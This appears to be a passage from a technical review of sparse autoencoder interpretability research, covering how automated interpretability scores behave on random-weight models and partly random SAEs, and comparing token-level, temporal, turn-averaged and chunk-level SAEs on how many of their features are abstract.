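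A feature for the word "rate" can score almost perfectly on both tasks. Its description is "the word rate", and that word appears in every activating passage and in none of the others, so the model only has to check for it. Passages are harder to classify for a monetary-policy feature, because one about mortgages or a currency crisis may be a borderline case. If the model misjudges 4 of 50 activating passages and 3 of 50 others, its accuracy is 93%. The more abstract feature gets the lower score, even though its description is correct.

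As with the feature for "don't stop" and "can't stop", a description that is too broad can score well. Suppose a feature is active on "rate" only in texts about monetary policy, but its description is again "the word rate". Passages about heart rates would expose the mistake, but the non-activating passages are usually chosen at random. If one passage in 200 uses "rate" in another sense, a sample of 50 contains 0.25 such passages on average, so the mistake usually doesn't lower the score. The sample is just as unlikely to contain a paraphrase that the feature misses. The score therefore includes neither the surface-form test nor the cue-word test.

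### Language models with random weights

A language model with random weights has learned nothing about monetary policy or errors in code. If interpretability scores measured abstractness, they should be much lower for SAEs trained on such a model. Heap and colleagues tested this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at several layers, with 64 features for each dimension of the activation vectors and 32 active per token. They compared the ordinary trained models with four other versions:

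- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise, matched to the mean and variance of the original weights
- the same, but with the trained input and output token vectors left in place
- a control with trained weights, in which every token received a fresh random input vector each time it occurred

For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write and test the descriptions. In the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Detection gave similar results. The random models were also closer to the trained one than to the control on measures of reconstruction. So the score measures whether features follow a consistent pattern in the text, but that pattern can be a token just as easily as a concept.

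Random weights lowered the scores more in the smallest models than in the largest. Dictionary size may be part of the reason, since the SAEs had about 33,000 features for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionaries could have a separate feature for each token. However, varying the dictionary size eightfold for a model with 160 million parameters made little difference to the comparison between trained and random weights.

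The average score hides how closely individual features can follow single tokens. Heap and colleagues list nine sample features from the random models, and each is active on only one token in all the passages shown, such as "papers" or "small". One responds to "Christian" in both "Christian leaders" and "Hans Christian Andersen", so it follows the token regardless of meaning. The automatic descriptions can sound far more abstract. A feature for "Stark" is active in passages about an orchestra from Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark, but its description refers to individuals or entities that have authority over something.

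Token entropy does separate the models, since it rises with depth only in the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also compared the entropy of individual features with their scores. In the random models, features active on a wider range of tokens tended to score worse. This relationship was weaker in the trained model, where some features had both high entropy and a high score. The average score could not identify these features, which are better candidates for abstract ones because their descriptions correctly predicted activity on many different tokens.

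### Why random models have describable features

Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve sparse structure already present in its input. Suppose an input vector $x$ is a sum of a few feature directions, where $D$ contains all the directions, $z$ contains their strengths (mostly zero), and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a matrix of random weights $W$ gives

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon .$$

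The output contains the same features at the same strengths, but in new directions, which an SAE can still learn. In a language model, the word "papers" has the same input vector at every occurrence, and random layers may turn it into similar vectors each time. An SAE can then learn a feature for "papers" even though the model has learned nothing about the word. In the control, the input vector for "papers" changes at every occurrence, so there is no consistent direction to preserve.

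Random networks may also create sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network, the outputs looked fairly sparse even when the inputs were dense random noise. They did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

In 2023, however, Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores clearly separated trained weights from random ones in their one-layer model. Many features in the random version responded to single tokens, such as "span" and "file". The others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts, such as code, and the researchers could not describe them in a way that made much sense. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. Both studies found single-token features in random models, and the larger gap in Bricken and colleagues' scores is consistent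 with Heap and colleagues' finding that random weights mattered more in small models.

Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* mostly blame the scoring method for the similar scores of trained and random models. One argues that single-token features, which random models also have, are the easiest for a language model to describe. Another would bet that features from random models are much worse than those from trained models. These views are largely compatible with the paper, since Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores can't establish that SAEs find more in trained models.

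### Recovering a known list of features

Random models can't show how many of a real model's features an SAE finds, because nobody has a complete list of those features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data whose features were all known. Each vector was built from about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The SAEs also had 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, matching the data's number of features and sparsity. A true feature counts as recovered here if the cosine between its direction and some decoder direction is above 0.8.

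In one version of the data, every feature was equally common. In a more realistic version, the most common feature appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000.

| SAE design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, realistic frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67% of the variance with equal frequencies, and all four explained about 71% with realistic frequencies. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true features.

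With realistic frequencies, the SAEs recovered mostly the most common features. This is unsurprising because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the rarer half for less than 1%, so an SAE can ignore most features with little effect on its reconstruction error. Dooms and Wilhelm gave a similar explanation for token-level features. But the features in this experiment were random directions with no meaning, so it can't show that SAEs miss abstract features in particular. An SAE that favors common features could recover a common topic and miss a rare word.

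The artificial data are open to two objections. First, the features occur independently, whereas real concepts often occur together. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that correlations would only make recovery harder. Second, the space is very crowded. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the cosine between a direction and its nearest neighbour, ignoring sign, is typically about 0.36. The corresponding figure in *SynthSAEBench* is 0.15, and *SynthSAEBench* estimates that a billion features would overlap to a similar degree in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. But crowding alone can't explain the failures, because TopK recovered nearly everything when the frequencies were equal.

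*SynthSAEBench* also includes correlations and hierarchies among its 16,384 features, and SAEs look better on it. *SynthSAEBench* measured how well each SAE feature detected the true feature it matched best, using the F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best design, Matryoshka, averaged 0.88. Classifiers trained directly on the true labels averaged 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features, so the SAEs fell short of what was possible. The F1 score doesn't penalise an SAE for true features that none of its features match.

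When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark, TopK again did best, but Matryoshka came last. *SynthSAEBench* did not test TopK, and the two papers used different training settings and measures of recovery. Because the ranking changes so much with these choices, the 7–9% figure is a poor guide to what SAEs recover from real models.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real language models, mainly at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features. They trained each SAE normally and then trained versions in which part of it was random:

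- In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions are random and never change.
- In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder weights are random and never change, so training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

Besides interpretability, they measured probing and editing. For probing, they picked the one feature that best separated texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and trained a simple classifier on it. Guessing would be right half the time. For editing, they replaced some of the feature activations at a word such as "Paris" with those at "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French. The editing score averages how well the edit makes the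 intended change and how well it preserves everything else, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. For each version, it uses the better of two ways of drawing the random directions.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
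| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.87 on interpretability, and the trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions match trained SAEs, but they compare the trained SAE with the best random version for each measure, and no single random version came close on every measure. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen-decoder version, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen version.

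The word "match" also understates how often the fully trained SAEs were better. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, they were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. They were better at reconstruction in all 30.

The 0.03 difference in interpretability may also be real. Chanin scored another Gemma SAE five times and estimated that two single scores must differ by at least 0.016 before the difference is reliable. That threshold is only a rough guide for a different SAE, but 0.03 is above it. The score is less useful for comparing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, and only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish them. Automated interpretability was not one of the seven.

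### How much the frozen versions can learn

The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A decoder direction of length one can satisfy the limit by combining its random start $r$ with a perpendicular direction $u$ that it learns:

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u .$$

If $u$ is the direction of a real concept, its cosine with the decoder direction is about 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start would almost never bring a decoder direction to a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given concept, but a feature can capture a good deal of a concept at a lower cosine.

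They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves room for a learned part of about 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Both scores therefore depend little on how far the decoder can move, which supports the claim that they are weak evidence that the directions are correct.

The encoder affects interpretability scores more than the decoder does, because the scores depend on where a feature activates, which the encoder determines. Both versions with a restricted decoder leave the encoder free to learn, so the frozen-encoder version is the stricter test of whether random activation patterns are interpretable. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so learning where to activate seems to help, although a sizeable minority of random patterns are still easy to describe.

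Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs also learn less than their reconstructions suggest. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, while most of its decoder directions were still near their random starts. But directions that look random early in training may still improve after reconstruction has levelled off. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, measured how closely the decoder directions from separate training runs agreed. For a small model trained on arithmetic, reconstruction levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but agreement between TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs.

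### Random models and random SAEs

The two studies have different implications for abstraction because one randomised the language model and the other randomised part of the SAE. A language model with random weights can't infer what a text is about, so the high-scoring features found in it must reflect simpler regularities. Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact, so its activation vectors still contained whatever the model had inferred. A partly random SAE could therefore have abstract features without finding the directions the model uses.

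Some of the best-scoring features in the partly random SAEs have abstract descriptions, such as words for kindness and good character, or expressions about future events and deadlines. Korznikov and colleagues read the activating passages and judged that many of these features represent high-level concepts. They did not test the features on paraphrases, so some may detect only a list of typical words.

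Neither study measures how many features in an ordinary dictionary are shallow. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. An average score also does not change the evidence for features that researchers have tested individually, such as the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Harder test passages, such as translations and texts that use the same words in another sense, would make the score more informative. But "the word 'rate'" would still perfectly describe a feature for that word. To estimate how many features are abstract, someone has to judge what each feature responds to, preferably without knowing which SAE it came from.

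## Training features on longer spans or with token identity removed

If an SAE's features mostly represent words and short phrases, the language model may represent little else, or the SAE's training may miss more abstract content. To test this, researchers can change the SAE's training while keeping the language model fixed. If the new SAE learns more abstract features, the activation vectors already contained that content, though this doesn't show that the model uses it. A failure is less informative, because another training method might still succeed.

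Lubana and colleagues give a reason to suspect that SAE training itself produces narrow features. They estimated how many dimensions are needed to describe the vectors at each position in a text, and the number grew steadily with position, as expected if later tokens carry more accumulated content. The standard SAE objective assumes that the number of active features follows the same distribution at every position. They prove that if an SAE is limited to too few features for the content present, some very similar vectors must activate different sets of features. A gradual change in content would then look like a series of jumps between narrow features.

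### Giving each token its own vector

Dooms and Wilhelm removed the need for features that only identify the current token. Their tokenized SAE has a lookup table with one vector $\ell_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \ell_t + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

The encoder is unchanged, but the features only have to reconstruct what the table leaves out. Each token's table entry starts as the vector the model produces for that token with no text before it, and training then adjusts the entry.

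In the earlier example, the vector at "rate" was (3, 1.2, 1.6), the sum of three units of the "rate" direction and two of the monetary-policy direction. If the table supplies (3, 0, 0) for "rate", the remainder is (0, 1.2, 1.6), which the monetary-policy feature can rebuild alone. At "taux" in the French sentence, the table supplies (0, 2.4, −1.8) and leaves the same remainder. A combined feature for "rate" in monetary texts also loses its advantage. It lowered the penalty by covering the word and the topic with one activation, but with the table, the topic feature also needs only one, and it works in both languages.

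In GPT-2 small, tokenized SAEs reconstructed vectors as well as ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features, and they reached the ordinary SAEs' final quality 6 to 10 times sooner. In Pythia-1.4B, replacing the vectors at layer 12 with an ordinary SAE's reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 7.6%, compared with 4.5% for a tokenized SAE. The improvement was proportionally smaller at layer 20 (15.5% against 12.1%), and these SAEs were trained only briefly.

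Better reconstruction doesn't make features more abstract, so Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 features from each of five SAEs without knowing which SAE each feature came from. They scored complexity from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning) and consistency from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (no exceptions).

| SAE at layer 8 of GPT-2 small | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.1 | 3.6 |
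| ReLU with lookup table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| TopK with lookup table | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Public SAE, no lookup table | 2.5 | 4.1 |

The table nearly tripled the complexity score of the ReLU features. But the public SAE scored 2.5 without a table, so the large gains may partly reflect weak baselines. Dooms and Wilhelm call the ratings preliminary because the samples were small.

Fewer than 5% of the tokenized SAEs' features responded strongly to any single token presented alone, but many still responded to short phrases. Among the first 25 or so features of the TopK version, only one had an overall theme (movie storylines), while most of the others responded to parts of words or to phrases such as "shown that". This fits the idea that SAEs learn features for frequent patterns, because the table covers single tokens but not common phrases. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the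 table to phrases.

The lookup table works like a second dictionary with about 50,000 entries, exactly one of which is active on each token. The token-level features have largely moved into this table, so they disappear from the main dictionary partly because they are now counted elsewhere. What the freed features learn instead matters more, but the only direct evidence comes from the small rating study and a few examples. One of the better examples is a feature that responds to injury, erosion, toxic fumes and foreclosure, which all involve harm but share few words.

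### Rewarding similarity between neighbouring tokens

A lookup table makes token features unnecessary but doesn't reward features that follow a topic. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) added a reward for such features in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume that two kinds of variable determine what a speaker says next. High-level variables, such as meaning and intent, stay nearly the same throughout a passage, while low-level variables, such as a word's grammatical gender, belong to a particular token.

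Their Temporal SAE reserves the first 20% of its features for high-level variables and the other 80% for low-level ones. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the high-level features have to reconstruct each vector as well as they can by themselves, and the whole dictionary has to reconstruct it too:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t^{\text{high}} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} .$$

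The last term compares neighbouring tokens. Each batch contains $N$ pairs of neighbours, and $z_t^{(i)}$ stands for the high-level activations at the later token of pair $i$. With $s$ for cosine similarity, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)} ,$$

plus the same expression with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. It is low when a token's high-level features resemble those of its own neighbour more than those of tokens from other pairs.

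Suppose a batch has two pairs, and each token has a similarity of 0.9 to its own neighbour and 0.1 to the other pair's. The expression then equals about 0.37. If the high-level features were identical on all text, every similarity would be 1 and the expression would rise to ln 2, or 0.69, so a feature can't lower the loss just by being active everywhere. When the researchers replaced this term with a simple penalty on changes between neighbours, which lacks that protection, accuracy on the topic test described below fell by 7 percentage points in Pythia-160m.

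### What Temporal SAE features contain

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 features on Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B, then tested them on exam questions from many subjects. They trained classifiers on the SAE activations to predict three properties of each token:

- topic, meaning the subject of the exam question
- context, meaning which question the token came from
- part of speech

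Temporal SAEs did clearly better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on topic and context, and little or no worse on part of speech. The pattern held for both models and on two other text datasets. Reconstruction was only slightly worse, with the Temporal SAE for Gemma explaining 75% of the variance and the BatchTopK SAE 76%. The two had the same automated interpretability score, 0.83, although the classifiers showed clear differences in content.

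The topic result is more informative than the context result. The contrastive term directly rewards features that distinguish one passage from another, so better performance on context is close to what the SAE was trained to do. The term doesn't directly reward similarity between different questions on the same subject. But a classifier could recognise a medical question by its vocabulary, and the researchers didn't test whether the features stay the same when the text is translated or paraphrased.

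One variation compared each token with a random earlier token instead of its immediate neighbour, so that features had to stay similar over longer distances. Context accuracy rose by 11 points, but topic accuracy fell by 2. If greater persistence made features more abstract, one would expect topic accuracy to rise as well.

The separation into two levels is also only partial. The low-level features contain less information about topic and context, but both groups contain about the same amount of information about parts of speech. Some features still follow spelling. One is described as "words related to Colorado or colon", and its number in the dictionary suggests that it belongs to the high-level group.

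When the researchers joined an extract from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and part of the Bhagavad Gita, the most active features of the Temporal SAE changed at the joins, whereas those of a Matryoshka SAE fluctuated from token to token. In another spliced text, some features stayed active into the next, unrelated passage. Because the encoder reads only one vector at a time, the later vectors must still carry information from the earlier passage.

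In the output test, which used 30 features in Gemma, steering with Temporal features also gave a better balance between producing the intended concept and keeping the text coherent. At high strengths, the Matryoshka features often made the model repeat tokens. However, steering adds a feature at every token, and Temporal features normally stay active over many tokens, so they may steer well because they are persistent rather than abstract. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) has since used a Temporal SAE to follow features labelled as calculation and reasoning during a model's training on mathematics problems.

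### Averaging over a whole turn

Another approach gives the SAE one average vector for a whole stretch of text. Suppose a 100-token passage is about monetary policy and contains the word "rate" four times. If the topic has strength 2 at every token, its average strength is also 2. If the word has strength 3 at its four tokens and 0 elsewhere, its average strength is 0.12. At a single "rate" token, leaving out the word gives a larger squared error than leaving out the topic (9 versus 4). In the average vector, leaving out the topic still gives an error of 4, while leaving out the word gives only 0.0144.

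Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained an SAE on the average vector of each assistant reply in a large collection of conversations, using Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The loss is the ordinary reconstruction error, with the average in place of a token's vector. They compare averaging to a filter that removes rapid fluctuations from a signal.

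For each of 2,000 new replies, a language model judged which of two lists of feature descriptions better covered a summary of the reply's content, form and tone. The turn-averaged features won 87.9% of their comparisons. Part of this advantage may come from the descriptions, because the model that wrote them saw whole replies for the turn-averaged features but highlighted tokens for the ordinary ones, so it was more likely to describe whole replies in the first case. A text-similarity measure that didn't use a judge gave a much smaller difference, with 0.663 for the turn-averaged features and 0.647 for the better of two ways of listing the ordinary ones.

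One feature of the turn-averaged SAE seems to capture much more than topic. It was active on a reply that wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the correct answer is 88), and it was described as incorrect answers to puzzles of this kind. The ordinary SAE had features only for digits and numerical reasoning. If the turn-averaged feature responds to the error, it is as abstract as the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. But both published examples for it contain wrong answers, so it may just respond to this type of puzzle, whether or not the answer is right. Changing 95 to 88 in the reply would test this.

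### Predicting the neighbouring passage

An average still contains any wording or formatting that recurs throughout the passage. Wang and colleagues therefore separated the effect of averaging from that of asking the SAE to predict different text. They split documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and ran neighbouring chunks, $A$ and $B$, through Qwen3.5-9B separately, so that neither could influence the other's vectors. With $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ for the average vectors and $\hat{y}$ for the SAE's output, the main terms of the two basic losses are

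$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert_2^2 , \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big( \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A \rVert_2^2 \Big) .$$

The Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average it receives. The Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk, so details that appear in only one of the two chunks don't help it. The Joint-Chunk SAE does both, using half of its dictionary to predict the neighbour and the whole dictionary to reconstruct its own input. All these SAEs, and the BatchTopK and Temporal SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained for comparison, had 65,536 features and were trained on the same billion tokens.

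Researchers tested whether SAE features connect related passages that use different words by using the features to search for a chunk's partner from the same document among 749 candidates of equal length. The chunk and its partner shared at most a tenth of their combined vocabulary. The Cross-Chunk SAE ranked the partner in the top five in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, the better of the two token-level SAEs. Random guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time.

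This shows that the vectors contain a good deal of shared information beyond individual words. But the Cross-Chunk SAE was trained on a task very close to finding another chunk from the same document. Two chunks may also share an author's style, a layout or a kind of notation, and limiting shared words doesn't remove these.

In a less closely matched test, Wang and colleagues used SAE features to find each scientific paper's nearest neighbours, then counted how many came from the same field.

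| SAE | Neighbours from the same field |
|---|---|
| Cross-Chunk | 70.6% |
| Temporal | 67.8% |
| BatchTopK | 66.7% |
| Mean-Chunk | 66.6% |

Averaging alone made no difference here, but predicting the neighbour helped by about four points. In economics and mathematics, the token-level SAEs did better than the Cross-Chunk SAE.

### Backtracking without its cue words

Wang and colleagues also tested whether features for reasoning depend on words such as "wait". They had a language model write 500 passages for each of five relations, including backtracking, planning, and cause and effect. For each relation, they used 400 passages to choose one feature from each SAE and kept 100 for testing. They set each feature's threshold so that it responded to at most 5% of a set of ordinary documents.

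The language model then wrote two versions of each test passage, one that kept the relation but removed the cue words, as in the surface-form test, and one that kept cue words but removed the relation, as in the cue-word test. For backtracking, the Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the passages without cue words, while the BatchTopK and Temporal features each detected under 5%. The threshold allowed features to respond to up to 5% of ordinary documents, so the two token-level features did no better on these passages than they might on unrelated text.

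This result is the strongest evidence from these methods that dictionary training makes some features shallower than the model's own representations. One Mean-Chunk feature detects information about backtracking in the vectors that the features chosen from two ordinary dictionaries miss. The result is weaker evidence that those dictionaries lack such a feature, because the researchers chose features using passages that often contained cue words. This favors a detector for "wait" over a feature that responds less strongly but doesn't need the word. A group of token-level features might also detect backtracking together.

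The design of the test also worked against the token-level SAEs. The researchers found words that activated the BatchTopK and Temporal features, removed them from one set of passages and added them to the other, but did not do the same for the Mean-Chunk features. They defend this choice as practical, because someone searching for examples of reasoning would want to find those without the usual words. On the original passages, the Temporal SAE detected more of the reasoning than any other SAE.

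The results also depended on how documents were scored. A token-level feature counted as a detection if it exceeded its threshold at any single token. When Wang and colleagues instead averaged the BatchTopK activations over 128 tokens and set new thresholds, the backtracking feature's detection rate on the original passages fell by 31 percentage points. Its false positive rate on passages with cue words but no backtracking fell by 24 points. Some of the feature's apparent dependence on cue words therefore came from scoring a whole document by a single token.

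The score is the average, across the five relations, of the share of passages detected without cue words and the share correctly ignored when only cue words were present. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%, while three variants of the Joint-Chunk SAE scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. A feature that never responded would score 50%, because it would miss every real case and ignore every false one. The chunk-level features are therefore better, but still far from reliable at detecting reasoning.

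### Encoding only what a step adds

*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* takes almost the opposite approach. Its encoder and decoder both receive everything before the current step, and the decoder also uses the features to generate that step. Encoding information that the decoder can infer from the earlier text makes the features less sparse without improving the result, so the features should represent only what is new.

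The table shows how well small neural networks predicted properties of a step from these features. The results are for school mathematics problems and the version based on Qwen2.5-0.5B. An extra network combined the token-level SAE's features over the step.

| Property | Simple baseline | Token-level SAE | Step-level SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the step (accuracy) | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.6% |
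| Length of the step (error in tokens) | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.1 |
| First token (perplexity, lower is better) | 61.0 | 61.6 | 4.1 |

The largest gains are for length and the first token, which are surface properties. This makes sense because the features must contain enough information to reproduce the step word for word. On harder problems, the token-level SAE predicted correctness better (86.9% vs. 82.7%). A larger unit of text therefore doesn't make features abstract if training still rewards exact wording.

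The results are also less direct evidence about an existing language model. The encoder and decoder start as copies of one and are then trained on the new task, so the features may reflect what the encoder and decoder learned during that training. The other methods in this section use activation vectors from an unchanged model.

### Persistence and abstractness

Temporal SAEs and averaging are both based on the assumption that the important information in a passage is what lasts through it. Lubana and colleagues split each vector into a part predictable from the preceding text and a new part, and they similarly describe the slowly changing information in the first part as abstract. Topics fit this assumption well, but how long information lasts is a different property from how abstract it is.

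| | Lasts through a passage | Appears at a few tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract content | Topic | Negation, an intermediate result |
| Surface form | Script, layout | The word "rate" |

A feature that responds to Arabic characters, regardless of the text's content, would do well under all these objectives. It is active on most tokens of an Arabic text and inactive on English, so it lowers the contrastive loss. Its activation stays high after averaging, and it helps predict the next chunk, which is probably in Arabic too.

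Grammatical gender shows the opposite problem. Bhalla and colleagues give it as an example of a low-level variable because it belongs to a particular word. But Brinkmann and colleagues found a gender feature that is shared across languages, which makes it abstract in the sense that it doesn't depend on one language's wording. The addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is similar, since nothing requires it to stay active on the tokens after the function's name.

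Der and colleagues observe that conceptual features in ordinary SAEs often activate at scattered positions instead of over a continuous stretch. They also cite earlier findings that models concentrate information at certain tokens, such as a full stop, where the vector summarises the preceding sentence, or the last token of a name, which carries much of the information about the person. Averaging dilutes both scattered features and concentrated information. If a negation has strength 10 at one token in a chunk of 128, it contributes only 0.08 to the average, while a topic with strength 1 at every token contributes 1. The negation can remain detectable if it also changes the vectors at later tokens, as the revised plan in a passage about backtracking presumably does. A brief "not" or an intermediate result that the model uses once may contribute much less to the average.

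In the step-level study, changing features shared by several steps altered the wording and sentence structure, while exchanging features specific to certain steps altered the order of the calculations. This suggests that the shared features represented style and the step-specific features represented reasoning in these cases, but the study shows only one example of each kind of change.

Wang and colleagues counted high-level features and found no larger a share in their Temporal SAE than in the BatchTopK SAE (about 17%), so training features to activate similarly on neighbouring tokens was not enough to raise the share. Averaging did raise it, to 34.8% in the Mean-Chunk SAE. The count covered only strongly activating passages, so it could not show whether the features missed paraphrases.

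Averaging also discards where in the text something happened. An ordinary code-error feature activates at the misspelt variable, but a feature for a whole program could show only that it contains an error somewhere. The sentences "The bank raised its rate but not its forecast" and "The bank raised its forecast but not its rate" contain the same words, so their averages may be hard to tell apart, even though the vectors at the individual words differ. Der and colleagues measured a related loss of detail by having a language model pick which of ten replies matched a set of feature descriptions. It picked the right reply 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and up to 95.0% with ordinary ones.

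Der and colleagues tried to capture both reply-level and token-level information in one dictionary. They trained half of its features to reconstruct the average vector for a reply, and the full set to reconstruct each token's vector. The token reconstructions were almost as accurate as an ordinary SAE's, with an error of 0.167 compared with 0.162. But the combined dictionary's features described whole replies much less completely than the turn-averaged SAE's, and were preferred in at most 31.5% of comparisons between the two.

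## What fraction of a dictionary is abstract

Wang and colleagues' figures of 17% and 35% are the shares of a dictionary's features that are abstract. This measure is easy to confuse with coverage, which is the share of the model's concepts that have a feature.

Suppose a model uses 200 abstract concepts and a dictionary has 1,000 features. If 150 of the features are abstract but 30 of them duplicate others, the dictionary covers 120 concepts. Its share of abstract features is 15% and its coverage is 60%. Adding 1,000 features for single words would halve the share to 7.5% and leave the coverage unchanged. The share determines how many abstract features someone is likely to see in a random sample, while the chance of finding a feature for a particular concept depends on the coverage.

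### A blinded count of random features

The most direct estimate of the share comes from Wang and colleagues, who drew 1,000 random features from each of their SAEs for layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B. A language model judged each feature from ten strongly activating passages, without knowing which kind of SAE it came from, and assigned it to one of three levels:

- **Level 0:** no general rule covers at least six of the passages.
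- **Level 1:** a surface rule, such as an exact word, a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, explains at least eight by itself.
- **Level 2:** one concept or function is the best explanation for at least six.

A feature counted as high-level if it reached level 2 and the judge found no sufficient surface rule. The table gives the results.

| SAE | What it learns to reconstruct | High-level features |
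|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Single tokens | 17.2% |
| Temporal | Single tokens, with a reward for similar neighbours | 16.8% |
| Joint-Chunk, three settings | The average of a passage, plus that of the next one | 29.5–34.4% |
| Mean-Chunk | The average of a passage | 34.8% |

With a random sample of $n$ features and an observed share $p$, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

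For 1,000 features, this gives a margin of 2.3 percentage points for BatchTopK and 3.0 for Mean-Chunk. Their difference is 17.6 points, with a margin of 3.8, so random sampling of features can't explain it. The difference between BatchTopK and Temporal is well within the margin. These margins don't include variation from retraining the SAEs, using another language model or changing the judge.

The remaining 83% of BatchTopK features include level 0 features, for which the judge found no consistent rule, so not all of the 83% are tied to particular words.

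### How the judge and the rubric affect the count

The judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and its mistakes could matter more than the sampling error. If it misses a share $m$ of the truly high-level features and wrongly accepts a share $w$ of the others, a true share $p$ will appear as

$$p(1-m) + (1-p)\,w .$$

Suppose the judge misses 20% of high-level features and wrongly accepts 10% of the others. The true share would then be 10.3% for BatchTopK, compared with the observed 17.2%, and 35.4% for Mean-Chunk, compared with the observed 34.8%. If the judge misses 30% and wrongly accepts 5%, the true shares would be 18.8% and 45.8%. These error rates are hypothetical, but Mean-Chunk has far more high-level features in both cases, so the comparison is more reliable than either percentage.

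The comparison could still be unfair if the judge makes different mistakes on different SAEs. The judge doesn't see activation values. If it also can't see which token activated the feature, it may fail to recognise an abstract feature that responds at one point in a passage, such as the addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. This would be less of a problem for features trained on whole passages. Hiding the token could also lead the judge to mistake some token-level features for abstract ones. For example, the judge would see ten mathematical passages for a feature that responds to "the" in mathematical prose, and might label the feature "mathematics". The rubric's instruction not to accept generic topical consistency partly prevents this, but it could also exclude some real topic features.

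The rubric also classes named entities as surface rules. Nearly all the strongest examples for the Golden Gate Bridge feature mention the bridge by name, so the feature would probably not count as abstract, even though it also responds to photographs and other languages. If one feature in ten followed a particular person, place or organisation across surface forms, and the judge rejected them all, counting them as abstract would raise the abstract share from 17% to 27%, a change four times the sampling error.

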